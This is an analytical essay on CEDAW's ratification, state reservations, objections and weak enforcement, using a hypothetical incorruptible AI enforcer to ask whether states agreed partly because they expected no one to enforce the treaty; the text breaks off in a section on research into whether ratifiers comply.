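# Treaty reservations, ratification without compliance, and what an AI enforcer would do to agreement

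## What does it mean to ratify a treaty, and where can a state agree without complying?

A human rights treaty is a written agreement in which states promise one another how they will treat the people under their rule. Many governments have joined such treaties. The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) had 189 parties in February 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women Opens Ninety-Second Session* (2026). Only a handful of states are outside it. Some of these governments joined on the condition that central duties would not apply to them, while others accepted the duties and then changed little at home.

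One explanation is that governments could accept demanding promises because they expected that nobody would make them keep those promises. If so, and if a powerful and incorruptible AI system one day holds states to the values they profess, as some people hope, it might remove the expectation that let them agree.

Slack, as used here, is the gap between what a state has formally agreed to and what anyone actually makes it do. A government benefits from slack when it ratifies a treaty in earnest and then fails to find the money for legal aid. A government that ratifies because it knows nobody will check relies on "hypocrisy slack", the part of the gap that a state uses knowingly.

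### From draft to ratification

The UN Commission on the Status of Women, established in 1946, decided in 1974 to prepare a single comprehensive convention, which became CEDAW, and approved a draft in December 1976. General Assembly working groups reviewed the text from 1977 to 1979. The final vote, on 18 December 1979, was 130 to none, with 11 abstentions, according to the procedural history in the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women*.

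Adopting a treaty settles its wording, and each state then decides whether to join, so those 130 votes did not bind any state to treat women differently. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for joining.

CEDAW opened for signature on 1 March 1980. Because the convention also calls for ratification, signing it does not make a state a party. Bradley (2012), in *Treaty Signature*, calls this a "simple" signature, as opposed to a "definitive" one. Under the Vienna Convention, a simple signature creates one limited duty: the state must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has first made clear that it does not intend to join. A signatory that keeps its old marriage law has hardly defeated the purpose of CEDAW, even though that law may be just what the convention aims to change.

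Ratification is the act by which a state agrees to be legally bound by a treaty. Under CEDAW, the state deposits a document with the UN Secretary-General and becomes a party thirty days later. A state that never signed can accede instead, with the same effect. CEDAW entered into force on 3 September 1981, thirty days after the twentieth deposit. Once a state is a party, it must perform the treaty in good faith and may not use its national law as an excuse for failing to do so.

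On paper, this commits a state to a great deal. In the text adopted by the UN General Assembly, parties agree to pursue a policy of eliminating discrimination against women "by all appropriate means and without delay". They undertake to repeal discriminatory criminal laws, change discriminatory statutes and customs, and act against discrimination by private persons and companies. Article 16 extends equality to marriage, divorce, guardianship of children and family property, where many legal systems favored husbands and fathers.

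A state can limit its obligations when it joins a treaty by making a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the legal effect of some terms for that state. The United Nations' *Declarations, Reservations and Objections to CEDAW* lists Iraq's reservations, which excluded the duties to change discriminatory laws and customs and to repeal discriminatory penal provisions, along with the whole article on marriage and the family. CEDAW forbids reservations that are incompatible with its object and purpose, and other parties may lodge an objection, a formal statement that they do not accept a reservation. Even so, *Reservations*, by the women's rights organisation IWRAW Asia Pacific, describes CEDAW as the most heavily reserved treaty in the UN human rights system.

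### Reporting to the Committee

A new party to CEDAW must submit its first report within a year and another at least every four years after that. The reports go to the treaty body, the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women, whose 23 independent experts review how the parties carry out the treaty but cannot compel them to comply. The parties nominate and elect these experts. In the most recent election, on 26 June 2026, they filled 12 seats, according to IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Results of the CEDAW Elections 2026* (2026).

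Šimonović, a former chair of the Committee, describes its procedure in *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women*. The members read the state's report alongside "shadow reports" from non-governmental organisations and question a high-level government delegation. They then meet in closed session to draw up "concluding observations", which note progress and recommend measures. Since 2008 the Committee has also picked two matters for each state to report back on within one or two years. Separately, it issues general recommendations on what the convention's articles mean.

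Article 21 of CEDAW lets the Committee make "suggestions and general recommendations", but nothing in the treaty lets it fine a government, strike down a law or expel a party. A separate treaty, the Optional Protocol, adds two procedures for states that choose to join it. Individuals can complain to the Committee once they have exhausted the remedies in their own country, and the Committee can inquire into reliable allegations of grave or systematic violations. Both procedures also end in recommendations. The protocol had 116 parties in February 2026, and the other 73 parties to CEDAW had not joined it.

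The Committee has trouble using the powers it does have. As drafted, CEDAW gives it about two weeks a year to consider reports. The parties adopted an amendment in 1995 to lift that limit, but it needs 126 acceptances and had 83 by February 2026, UN Geneva reported. Meanwhile, the Committee has relied on extra time from the General Assembly. A shortage of money has since reduced its meeting time. The UN's treaty bodies together lost more than 30 per cent of their meeting time in 2025, and the Committee had to cancel its October session, which delayed its reviews of Iraq and seven other states until February 2026. The UN human rights office told the members that governments were not paying their dues. The summer 2026 session did not take place either, according to IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Beyond the UN's walls* (2026), and the United Nations has listed the next one for 5 to 30 October 2026. The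 Committee warned, in a statement carried by the Third World Network, that each cancellation reduces the number of states it reviews and complaints it considers.

Part of the delay comes from the states under review. For the February 2026 session, Honduras sent its follow-up report six months late, and Hungary and Ukraine sent theirs five months late. The Committee was also preparing reminders, its usual response to a missing report, for twelve other states, including China, France and Spain. In 2025, however, missing reports were a smaller problem than the Committee's backlog. In May of that year, IWRAW Asia Pacific, citing UN figures, counted 33 reports waiting for the Committee and 10 states overdue with a periodic report. Most governments will send in a report, but that does not mean they will do what the Committee recommends.

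### Five places where slack can lie

Slack can enter at five points along this route.

1. Reservations: a state excludes or alters a duty for itself and still counts as a party.
2. Vague wording: much of CEDAW asks for "all appropriate measures" and leaves open which measures those are, and by when.
3. Interpretation: a state picks the reading of a clause that costs it least, and usually nobody has the power to impose another.
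4. Weak detection and sanction: outsiders may never learn of a breach, and those who do learn of it can do little.
5. Plain non-compliance: a state has a clear duty, has made no reservation to it, and breaks it anyway.

The categories overlap. A valid reservation narrows the agreement itself, so a state that meets its narrowed duties is, strictly speaking, complying. Reservations are still on the list because they give a state the standing of a party without all of the treaty's duties. The line between an interpretation and a reservation can also be unclear. CEDAW gives rural women a right to adequate living conditions, including housing, water and electricity. When France ratified the treaty, it stated among its reservations that this did not mean supplying such services free of charge.

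Interpretation can also work against the state. CEDAW has no article specifically on violence against women, but in 1992 the Committee concluded in its General Recommendation No. 19 that several articles oblige states to protect women from violence, to investigate and punish it, and to provide compensation. The Committee was therefore asking states that had ratified in the 1980s to do things the text did not spell out. This placed little burden on them in practice because the Committee could not enforce its reading, but the burden would have been much greater under a strong enforcer.

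### Why other parties do not retaliate

Many treaties need no committee because each party can punish the others. If one country raises its tariffs in breach of a trade agreement, its partner can raise tariffs in return, and the first country's exporters who lose sales will complain to their own government. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supports this kind of response. If one party to a two-party treaty seriously breaches it, the other may suspend or end it. In a treaty with many parties, a state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.

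Answering a breach in kind does not work for human rights. If a party to CEDAW lets husbands decide where their wives may live, contrary to article 15, a neighbouring state could respond in kind only by taking the same freedom away from women in its own territory. It would gain nothing, the offending government would feel no pressure, and the women harmed would have had no part in the dispute. The law also forbids this response, because article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for provisions that protect the human person in treaties "of a humanitarian character". The neighbour also seldom has much at stake, because most of the injured women are citizens of the state that injured them.

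CEDAW offers the parties one route to a binding decision. Under article 29, a state can take a dispute about the convention to arbitration and, if the two sides cannot agree on how to organise the arbitration within six months, to the International Court of Justice. The same article lets any state opt out when it joins, and Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, China and India are among those that did. Otherwise, enforcement falls to domestic courts and campaigners, and to outside pressure such as public criticism or conditions on aid. A government that applies outside pressure takes on a burden for the benefit of another country's citizens.

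### The AI enforcer and the argument under test

The AI enforcer is a hypothetical superintelligent system, meaning one whose abilities far exceed those of any human, with authority that states have given it by agreement. It detects breaches and acts on them, and nobody can bribe it, threaten it or wear it down. These are large assumptions compared with how the Committee works. The Committee's 23 experts, whose work is unpaid according to their chair, depend on the state's own report and on whichever organisations can afford to contradict it, and they stop meeting when governments withhold their dues. Under this definition, the enforcer could still misread the treaty.

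*Treaty-Following AI* describes a more modest idea, in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) works for a state and follows its instructions except where they would violate a designated treaty. The agent would restrain only its own conduct. If a human registrar turned a woman away, a treaty-following agent in the next office would have no authority to intervene.

That proposal rests on the expectation that reliable compliance would make agreement easier, allowing states to conclude treaties they cannot conclude today. This expectation and the worry about slack can both be right, though they seem opposed, because they concern different bargains. *Treaty-Following AI* deals chiefly with new agreements about advanced AI and leaves existing treaties, including those on human rights, to later work. In an agreement on arms or dangerous AI, each government fears that its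 rivals will cheat, so guaranteed enforcement is a large part of what it wants. A government that joins CEDAW gains little from other parties' compliance, and most of its obligations concern what it does at home.

The argument under test is about that second kind of bargain:

1. States accept demanding values partly because they expect weak enforcement.
2. An AI enforcer would end that expectation.
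3. So states would not agree on those values, or would agree on much less.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim about why governments joined, so the record of who joined, on what terms, and what they did afterwards bears on it. CEDAW's text establishes only that governments could see enforcement would be weak, since the Committee could only make recommendations and states could opt out of the route to a court. This does not show that they joined because enforcement was weak, as a government that meant to comply anyway would have found the same clauses harmless. The absence of 73 parties from the Optional Protocol fits the premise, since a state that avoids a complaints procedure with no binding outcome would presumably avoid a binding one. But it does not prove the premise, because the protocol is two decades younger than the convention and some governments are merely slow to join. Estonia, for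 example, acceded to it only in July 2025.

Premise 2 depends on how the enforcer is designed. An enforcer ordered to honour every reservation would leave the slack that reservations provide untouched. The premise also depends heavily on how the enforcer interprets the text. A literal enforcer would follow the ordinary meaning of the words, whatever their authors expected, while a purposive one would try to achieve the rule's purpose, so a government could expect quite different demands from each.

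The third statement, the conclusion, assumes that states' other reasons for agreeing would be too weak to make them join if enforcement were certain. The premises do not establish this, and whether it is true depends on how large a part "partly" refers to. If the expectation of weak enforcement explains little of governments' willingness to join, a treaty might lose a few members under strict enforcement, but if it explains most of it, the treaty would never start. The conclusion also covers two very different outcomes. Having no agreement on women's rights would be worse than the present situation, but a shorter list of duties that every party performed might protect more women than CEDAW does now.

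## What have states kept out of CEDAW by reservation, and what does the law do about it?

In March 2026, 61 of CEDAW's 189 parties had a reservation or declaration on file, by a count of entries in the UN Treaty Collection, the public register of such statements. Another 18 states are still listed there but have withdrawn everything they filed. Some of the 61 entries are harmless. Germany's is a remark about self-determination, and the Netherlands' complains about political language in the preamble. Others exclude whole articles. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, what a state calls its statement makes no legal difference, so a "declaration" can be a reservation.

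### The articles that draw reservations

Most of the far-reaching reservations concern six articles.

- Article 2 is the general duty. Parties must write equality into their law, give women effective protection through the courts, and change or abolish the laws, customs and practices that discriminate against them.
- Article 5 requires parties to work on social and cultural patterns of conduct that rest on stereotyped roles or on the idea that one sex is inferior.
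- Article 9 gives women the same right as men to acquire, change or keep a nationality and, in paragraph 2, to pass it to their children.
- Article 15 covers equality before the law, including the capacity to make contracts and own property. Paragraph 4 adds the freedom to move and to choose where to live.
- Article 16 covers the family: entering a marriage, rights within it and at its end, parenthood, guardianship and property. Its second paragraph denies legal effect to child marriage.
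- Article 29 is the route to arbitration and the International Court of Justice.

In a 1998 statement, the Committee called articles 2 and 16 core provisions of the convention. States have made some of their widest reservations to these two articles.

### What the reservations exclude

The broadest reservations give another body of law priority over the convention without naming the duties it displaces. Saudi Arabia, which joined in 2000, declared that if a term of the convention contradicts Islamic law, "the Kingdom is not under obligation to observe the contradictory terms". The Maldives went further when it joined in 1993. It promised to comply except where the government itself might consider a provision contrary to Sharia, or Islamic law, which left the government to judge its own obligations. It also refused any duty to change its constitution or laws. In 1999, after several states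 had objected, the Maldives replaced this text with a narrower one, which an older United Nations list reproduces. The new text covered article 16, on marriage, and eligibility for public office where the constitution conflicted with the convention. The current version excludes only four subparagraphs of article 16.

States can also use their constitutions, like religious law, to limit their obligations under CEDAW. Pakistan made its accession subject to its constitution, and Tunisia will take no legislative decision under CEDAW that conflicts with the first chapter of its constitution. Liechtenstein reserves the right to apply its constitution's article on succession to the throne despite any obligation in the convention.

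Other states make reservations to specific core articles. Bangladesh does not consider itself bound by article 2 or by the equal rights of spouses during marriage and at its end, because it holds that they conflict with Sharia. Algeria is willing to apply article 2 if it does not conflict with the country's Family Code. Article 2 requires states to change discriminatory laws, so this condition protects the kind of law the article is meant to change. Bahrain excluded or qualified articles 2, 9(2), 15(4) and 16 when it joined in 2002. In 2016 it filed new wording, under which it will implement articles 2, 15(4) and 16 "without breaching the provisions of the Islamic Shariah". This is narrower than the earlier outright exclusion of article 15(4) but changes little for articles 2 and 16, and Bahrain described the revisions as editorial.

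Governments have also protected religious law and custom without invoking Sharia. India declared that it would apply the duties on stereotypes and marriage in line with its policy of not interfering in any community's personal affairs without its consent. Israel made reservations to the appointment of women as religious court judges where a community's law forbids it, and to article 16 where the communities' personal laws conflict with it. Niger reserved parts of articles 2, 5, 15 and 16 because they conflict with custom, which it said changes with time and cannot be abolished "by an act of authority".

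The United Kingdom excluded the throne, the peerage, the affairs of religious denominations and the combat effectiveness of its armed forces from its obligations. Malta reserved the right to keep taxing a married woman's income as her husband's, and Australia said it was not in a position to introduce paid maternity leave nationwide. These exclusions cover much less of the convention than Saudi Arabia's does, but they show that very different kinds of governments compared the text with their own laws and excluded what did not match.

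The most common reservation excludes article 29(1), which concerns not women's rights but how disputes between parties can reach the International Court of Justice. Thirty-nine parties have opted out of it, and for 16 of them, including Argentina, Brazil, China and Viet Nam, the register lists no other reservation or declaration. Most of the 39 give no reason beyond the principle that both sides should consent to a court. The United Arab Emirates, however, warned that the article "might provide an opening for certain States to bring other States to trial", and that a decision might then go against the state concerned. This is a rare case of a government putting on record that it wished to avoid enforcement. Not all 39 necessarily share this motive, since some routinely refuse the Court's jurisdiction whatever the subject of the treaty.

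The United States signed CEDAW in 1980 and has never ratified it, but it has made similar reservations elsewhere. When it ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it reserved the right to execute people for crimes committed as children, which article 6 of the covenant forbids. It accepted the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment only so far as its own constitution already banned such treatment. It also refused to restrict speech in the way article 20 requires, and declared that the covenant's main articles were not "self-executing", meaning that people could not rely on them directly in American courts. Eleven European parties objected. The reservation on cruel treatment, like Pakistan's declaration on CEDAW, makes the national constitution the limit of what the state accepts. The American limit is easier to determine, because the text names an article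 and a lawyer can look up the case law.

### How the law came to tolerate reservations

Under the League of Nations, a state could usually join a treaty with a reservation only if every other party accepted the reservation. After several Soviet-bloc states sought to join the 1948 Genocide Convention without accepting the International Court's jurisdiction, other states objected, and the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether a state could still become a party in such a case. In its 1951 advisory opinion, the Court answered by seven votes to five that it could, if its reservation was compatible with the convention's object and purpose. Each existing party would judge compatibility for itself.

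The judges reasoned that the parties to the Genocide Convention had no private advantages to trade, only a common interest in its aims, so excluding a state over a minor reservation would shrink the convention's reach and moral authority. They added that the parties could hardly have meant to sacrifice the convention's object to a vain desire for as many members as possible. Both concerns have remained in the law since, but in most cases no court has been able to weigh one against the other.

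The Vienna Convention of 1969 turned the opinion into general rules. Article 19 lets a state make a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty permits only other specified reservations, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Under article 20, a party that does not object within twelve months counts as having accepted the reservation, and an objection does not stop the treaty from entering into force between the two states unless the objector clearly says that it does. Article 21 sets out the legal effects of reservations and objections. Articles 22 and 23 let a state withdraw either one at any time and require reservations, objections and withdrawals to be in writing.

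Under article 21 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, objecting to a reservation can have almost the same legal effect as accepting it. Suppose Sweden objects to Bangladesh's exclusion of article 2 of CEDAW but still wants the convention to apply between them. Article 2 then does not apply between the two states "to the extent of the reservation", which is what Bangladesh asked for. Sweden must still ensure equality for women in Sweden, whatever Bangladesh does.

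Article 28(2) of CEDAW bans incompatible reservations without specifying who decides which ones are incompatible. The UN's earlier convention on racial discrimination treats a reservation as incompatible if at least two-thirds of the parties object, but CEDAW's drafters did not copy this rule.

### What objections achieved

In 1986 Sweden objected to reservations by Bangladesh, Brazil, Thailand and Tunisia. It argued that the reservations, if put into practice, would inevitably lead to discrimination against women, and that such reservations would make basic treaty obligations meaningless. The Netherlands objected to reservations by a longer list of states when it ratified in 1991, but said the convention would still be in force between those states and itself. Neither government was willing to refuse treaty relations with the reserving states, and under the Vienna rules their objections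 had no other practical force.

Of the four states Sweden objected to, Brazil withdrew its reservations on residence and marriage in 1994. Thailand and Tunisia still had reservations on marriage when the UN drew up the older list, some two decades after Sweden's objection, but have since withdrawn them. Bangladesh has kept its reservations to article 2 and one part of article 16. Sweden may have helped to keep the reservations under discussion, but the delays were so long that it is hard to credit its objection with the withdrawals.

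In some newer objections, governments have gone further, asserting that an invalid reservation falls away and leaves the state fully bound. When Belgium and Canada objected to Brunei's reservation, both declared that the convention would enter into force "in its entirety, without Brunei Darussalam benefiting from its reservation". Belgium used the same formula against Oman but left it out of its objection to Qatar, which joined in 2009. Austria took a middle course with Saudi Arabia. It refused to regard the general reservation as affecting any provision essential to the convention's purpose until the Saudi government explained what the reservation covered. Whether an invalid reservation leaves a state fully bound is unsettled, and an enforcer would have to decide.

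### If a reservation is invalid, what is left?

The law offers three possible answers. The state may be bound without its reservation, which lawyers call severance. It may be bound with the reservation, so the excluded duty does not apply to it. Or its consent to the treaty may be invalid, in which case it is not a party.

The European Court of Human Rights severed an invalid reservation in *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988). A police board in Lausanne had fined Marlène Belilos for joining an unauthorised demonstration, and no court could fully review the board's findings of fact. Switzerland relied on a declaration it had made when ratifying the European Convention on Human Rights, which said that the right to a fair hearing guaranteed only ultimate control by the judiciary. The Court treated the declaration as a reservation and found it invalid because it was too vague and lacked the required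 account of the Swiss law it was meant to protect. It then held Switzerland to the full right because Switzerland plainly regarded itself as bound by the Convention whether or not the declaration was valid. This reasoning rests largely on Switzerland's own intention, so it would be harder to apply to a government that had said it would not be bound without its reservation.

The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant on civil and political rights, adopted the same approach in its General Comment 24 of 1994. It claimed the task of judging whether reservations were compatible with the covenant, and stated that an unacceptable one would generally be severable. The United States replied that its reservations were integral to its consent, and that its whole ratification could be void if any of them proved ineffective. The United Kingdom also rejected severance, arguing that a state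 that ratifies with a reservation fundamentally incompatible with the treaty does not become a party unless it withdraws the reservation. Both governments also denied that the Committee could make a binding decision on the matter.

In 2011 the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafts and clarifies international law, tried to reconcile these positions in its *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties*. Under the Guide, an invalid reservation is void from the start, whether or not anyone objects. The state is presumed to be bound by the treaty without the reservation, unless it has expressed a contrary intention or one can be shown in some other way. The state may also declare at any time that it does not intend to be bound without the reservation, but if a treaty body finds the reservation invalid, it should do so within twelve months. The Guide is not binding,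 and not all states have accepted this part of it.

Much depends on the choice in Saudi Arabia's case. The country has a general reservation in favour of Islamic law and a specific one on children's nationality under article 9(2), and it has excluded article 29(1). CEDAW permits that exclusion, so it is valid on any view. Suppose an enforcer finds the two reservations incompatible with the convention.

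| Outcome | What Saudi Arabia owes | What the enforcer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bound without the two reservations | Every duty in CEDAW except submission to arbitration and the Court. A Saudi mother must be able to pass on her nationality as a father can. | Require changes to nationality and family law that the government refused in writing when it joined |
| Bound with them | Only the terms that do not contradict Islamic law, and nothing on children's nationality | Rule on what Islamic law requires, or accept the government's answer |
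| Not bound | Nothing under CEDAW, not even a report | Treat as an outsider a state that has been on the list of parties since 2000 |

Keeping the reservations may require an enforcer to make the boldest rulings, even though it looks like the most modest option. Governments that invoke Islamic law disagree about what it forbids. Morocco once reserved the whole of article 16 on the ground that equality between spouses was incompatible with Sharia, but it has since withdrawn that reservation. Afghanistan joined without any reservations. The enforcer would have to choose among readings of a religious law or let Saudi Arabia define its own duties.

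Severance gives women the most protection on paper. Goodman, in *Human Rights Treaties, Invalid Reservations, and State Consent* (2002), defended it as a presumption that respects state consent, because a government may add a reservation without making it a condition of joining. That is plausible for many of the smaller CEDAW reservations. Malta, for example, would probably have joined without its reservation on married women's tax returns. It is much less plausible for a reservation to the entire treaty, and the American reply to General Comment 24 is direct evidence that at least one government would rather give up a treaty than its reservations to it.

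CEDAW also has no clause on leaving, so a state held to the treaty without its reservation may have no clear lawful way out except the one in the Guide. Under the present system that hardly matters, because a finding of invalidity brings the government only a paragraph of criticism. If the enforcer acted on the finding, Saudi Arabia would have twelve months to decide between accepting equal family law and leaving the convention. Its accession in 2000 does not show which it would choose, because the government has never had to decide.

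### Who reserves, and who withdraws

If governments joined because they expected nobody to enforce the treaty, many of them had no need to enter reservations. A government that intends to ignore article 16 can ratify the whole treaty and avoid Sweden's objection. Neumayer, in *Qualified Ratification* (2007), found that liberal democracies entered more reservations and similar statements to the main UN human rights treaties than other states did. His comparison counts sweeping exclusions and minor qualifications alike, and democracies enter many minor ones. But the finding fits the idea that a state with working courts sees a treaty as something that might bind it. Hill, in *Avoiding Obligation* (2016), likewise treats reservations as a way for governments to escape duties that would require change at home.

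In *Reserving Rights* (2020), Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky shifted attention from states to clauses, and found that states were more likely to reserve against provisions that imposed demanding obligations. CEDAW reservations seem to fit this pattern. No standing reservation names article 10, on education, or article 12, on health, even though schools and clinics are expensive. Those articles require "all appropriate measures", and a poor or reluctant government can always claim to be taking some. It is harder to claim partial compliance on nationality, because a mother either can or cannot pass hers on to her children. It may also be that few governments object in principle to educating girls, so the register alone cannot show whether the wording of an article or its subject explains the lack of reservations.

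These findings are evidence both for and against the argument that weak enforcement made agreement possible. Many governments entered reservations to duties they did not intend to carry out, which counts against the idea that everyone signs cynically. But the findings also suggest that governments try to get out of duties they expect to constrain them in practice. If every government expected every duty to constrain it, there would presumably be more reservations, and broader ones.

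States often withdraw reservations. A 1989 United Nations compilation listed withdrawals by France, Ireland, New Zealand, the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia. The three Soviet governments withdrew their reservations excluding the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Comparing the older UN list with the current register shows that about 20 states have since dropped or narrowed a reservation. France has withdrawn its reservation on services for rural women, Jordan and Oman theirs on where women may live, and Algeria, Egypt, Iraq, Morocco and Tunisia theirs on children's nationality.

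A withdrawal often records a reform that has already happened. Egypt changed its nationality law in 2004 and withdrew the reservation in 2008. Algeria and Morocco also changed their laws before withdrawing their reservations. Criticism from the Committee and other states may have encouraged the reforms, as may local campaigns by mothers whose children had no papers, but it is unclear from the dates which of these mattered. Other withdrawals are weaker evidence of reform. North Korea withdrew its reservations on discriminatory laws and children's nationality in November 2015, but women there probably gained little at the time. Morocco dropped its reservation to article 16 but kept a declaration that it will apply article 2 only where this does not conflict with Sharia. Where enforcement is weak, a government risks little by withdrawing a reservation, because it can still ignore the duty with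 few consequences.

### The case for letting states reserve

The oldest defence of reservations, which the International Court of Justice gave in 1951, is that they bring in states that would otherwise stay out. The Optional Protocol to CEDAW forbids reservations, which may be one reason fewer states have joined it. But Iran, Somalia, Sudan, Tonga and the United States were still outside CEDAW itself in April 2022, according to IWRAW Asia Pacific's *State and Non-State Parties to CEDAW*, even though any of them could have tried to join with reservations as broad as Saudi Arabia's.

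A state's membership of CEDAW can help its critics at home even when its reservations are broad. Yasmeen Hassan of the women's rights organisation Equality Now told the news agency Inter Press Service (*GENDER*, 2009) that the broad reservations of many countries "nullify their commitment to gender equality". She added that these countries still have to report on the situation of women, which gives campaigners a platform. Campaigners would lose that platform if the AI enforcer held such a state's consent void.

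Reservations are also public. Anyone can look up what Kuwait refused and raise it with the next Kuwaiti delegation, which they couldn't do with a private intention to disobey. A specific reservation is about as honest as slack in a treaty can be, because the other parties know which obligations the state has not accepted. This defence is weakest for general reservations, which let a state be a party without anyone knowing what it has promised. The Vienna rules let a state withdraw either kind with a single letter, and 18 states have withdrawn all of theirs.

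### Afghanistan

Afghanistan shows that ratifying a treaty without reservations does not prove a state is committed to it. It ratified CEDAW in March 2003, and UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, lists it as having made no reservation or declaration. The Taliban took power in 2021 and have since excluded girls from secondary schools and universities, and women from most of public life. A rule of January 2026 lets men punish their wives for supposed offences, and the women have no legal remedy unless they have bruises or broken bones.

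Because Afghanistan never opted out of article 29, other parties can use it. In September 2024, Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands announced that they were taking formal steps under that article (German Federal Foreign Office, *Launch of an initiative on accountability for Afghanistan’s violations of CEDAW declaration*, 2024). They do not recognise the Taliban as Afghanistan's legitimate government, but hold that the state remains bound whoever runs it. By January 2025 they had 25 supporters (German Federal Foreign Office, *Initiative on accountability for Afghanistan’s violations of the UN Convention*, 2025). Morocco is one of them, although it has opted out of article 29, and a state that opts out can neither bring a case under the article nor face one.

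Before the four states can go to the International Court, they must try negotiation and then arbitration, and the Court can decline the case if they skip a step. The Democratic Republic of the Congo invoked CEDAW against Rwanda in 2002, and in 2006 the Court declined jurisdiction under article 29, partly because Congo had never proposed arbitration. In the same judgment, the Court upheld Rwanda's reservation excluding its jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention, reasoning that a reservation about jurisdiction doesn't change a state's duties under the treaty.

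Two years after the announcement, the four governments have not said publicly whether they have moved beyond negotiation. Arnpriester (2026), in *For Women and Girls in Afghanistan, Now Is the Moment*, called on them to disclose whether the talks had failed. Ahmadi and Kersten (2026), in *Two years ago, Canada and its allies moved to bring Afghanistan to the ICJ*, were still asking in late September whether anyone had sought arbitration. Beate Rudolf, head of the German Institute for Human Rights, and the Afghan rights advocate Shaharzad Akbar see no progress either. In Berliner Zeitung's *Unterdrückt von den Taliban*, they point out that German officials deal with Taliban representatives to deport rejected asylum seekers, which gives the impression that accountability has become a lower priority for Berlin. The negotiations may be moving in private, and a careful applicant has reason to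 build a record before going to court.

The case against Afghanistan is about as favourable to enforcement as a case could be, because Afghanistan made no reservation and did not opt out of the Court, and the Taliban issue their breaches as written decrees. Enforcement still depends on four governments deciding, year after year, that the rights of Afghan women are worth the trouble. If they reach the Court, it could order interim measures early, as Ahmadi and Kersten note, though a final judgment could take years.

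## Do states that ratify human rights treaties keep them?

Researchers rely on outside monitors to learn whether states keep human rights treaties, because most governments do not announce their breaches by decree, as the Taliban do. The main monitors are the US State Department and Amnesty International, whose annual reports describe conditions in each country. Since the late 1990s, political scientists and lawyers have turned these reports into scores and used them to compare states that ratified a treaty with states that did not, but they still disagree about what the comparison shows.

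The question is hard to answer partly because compliance differs from effect. A state complies if its conduct matches the treaty, and the treaty has an effect if it changes that conduct. A government whose police never tortured anyone complies with a ban on torture, but the ban has had no effect there. A government that cuts the number of its torture victims from thousands to hundreds because of a treaty is still breaking it.

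A treaty's effect is the harder of the two to measure, because states that join may already differ from those that don't. The distortion this causes is called a selection effect. Suppose ten states can join a treaty against torture, and the treaty changes nothing. The police torture 10 prisoners a year in each of five milder states and 60 in each of five harsher ones. If four milder states and one harsher one join, members average 20 victims a year and outsiders 50, so the treaty seems to reduce torture. If four harsher states and one milder one join, members average 50 and outsiders 20, so the treaty seems to increase it.

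States with poor human rights records sometimes ratify treaties before states with better records, though one might expect the reverse. Hathaway points out in *The Cost of Commitment* that Afghanistan and Colombia, where state torture was common, ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1987. Belgium and Iceland, whose records were much better, did not ratify it until the second half of the 1990s.

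### Governments that join and torture

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, challenged a field that had mostly assumed states keep their treaties. She collected data on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women in politics in 166 states over nearly forty years, treating each state in each year as one observation. She scored torture and fair trials from the State Department's reports, and used ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation, for civil liberties. Her measure of women's political equality was men's share of seats in the legislature. Lower figures are better in every row below, and the comparisons for the two regional treaties include only states that could have joined them.

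| Treaty | Measure | Ratifiers | Non-ratifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention against Torture | Torture, 1 to 5 | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Unfair trials, 1 to 4 | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Restrictions on civil liberty, 1 to 7 | 3.77 | 4.66 |
| Convention on the Political Rights of Women | Men's share of seats | 91% | 93% |
| American torture convention | Torture, 1 to 5 | 3.26 | 2.96 |
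| African Charter on Human Rights | Torture, 1 to 5 | 2.99 | 2.65 |

Ratifiers of the worldwide treaties did better on average, but mostly not by much, and ratifiers of the American and African treaties had worse torture scores than their neighbours. Some of the worst governments were as likely to have ratified as the best. About 40 per cent of the states with the least recorded torture had ratified the Convention against Torture, and so had about 40 per cent of those with the most. For the Genocide Convention, the rate was 50 per cent among states with no recorded genocide and 47 per cent in one of the worst categories. In the categories between those two, the rate rose and fell between under 10 per cent and 85 per cent, so it probably depends on a handful of countries.

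In *Justice Lost!*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) focused on repressive governments, using data on 182 states from 1976 to 2003. They graded each state from 1 to 5 on political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and killings, mainly using Amnesty's reports, and called a state repressive if it scored 3 or worse when it ratified. After controlling for wealth, democracy, war and region, they found that repressive states were as likely as others to join the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights or the Convention against Torture. By 2003 almost every state of either kind had joined at least one. That year, Amnesty's reports showed significant repression in 81 of 168 states, and the State Department's showed it in 88 of 176.

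Guatemala, for example, ratified CEDAW, its first worldwide human rights treaty, in 1982, while the government was imprisoning and murdering its opponents. It had joined all six main UN treaties by 1992. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, report that abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

Judging whether a state keeps a treaty does not require knowing whether the treaty changed its behavior. The ban on torture has no exceptions, so a party whose police torture prisoners is in breach, regardless of what they would have done without the treaty. Compliance with CEDAW is harder to judge because many of its duties are vague.

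### Do treaties make things worse?

To measure the treaties' effect as well as compliance, Hathaway estimated the score each state would be expected to have, given its level of democracy, income, population, wars, dependence on aid and score the year before. Most of her models also allowed for each country's usual score. She then tested whether years of membership in a treaty went with a better or worse score than this estimate.

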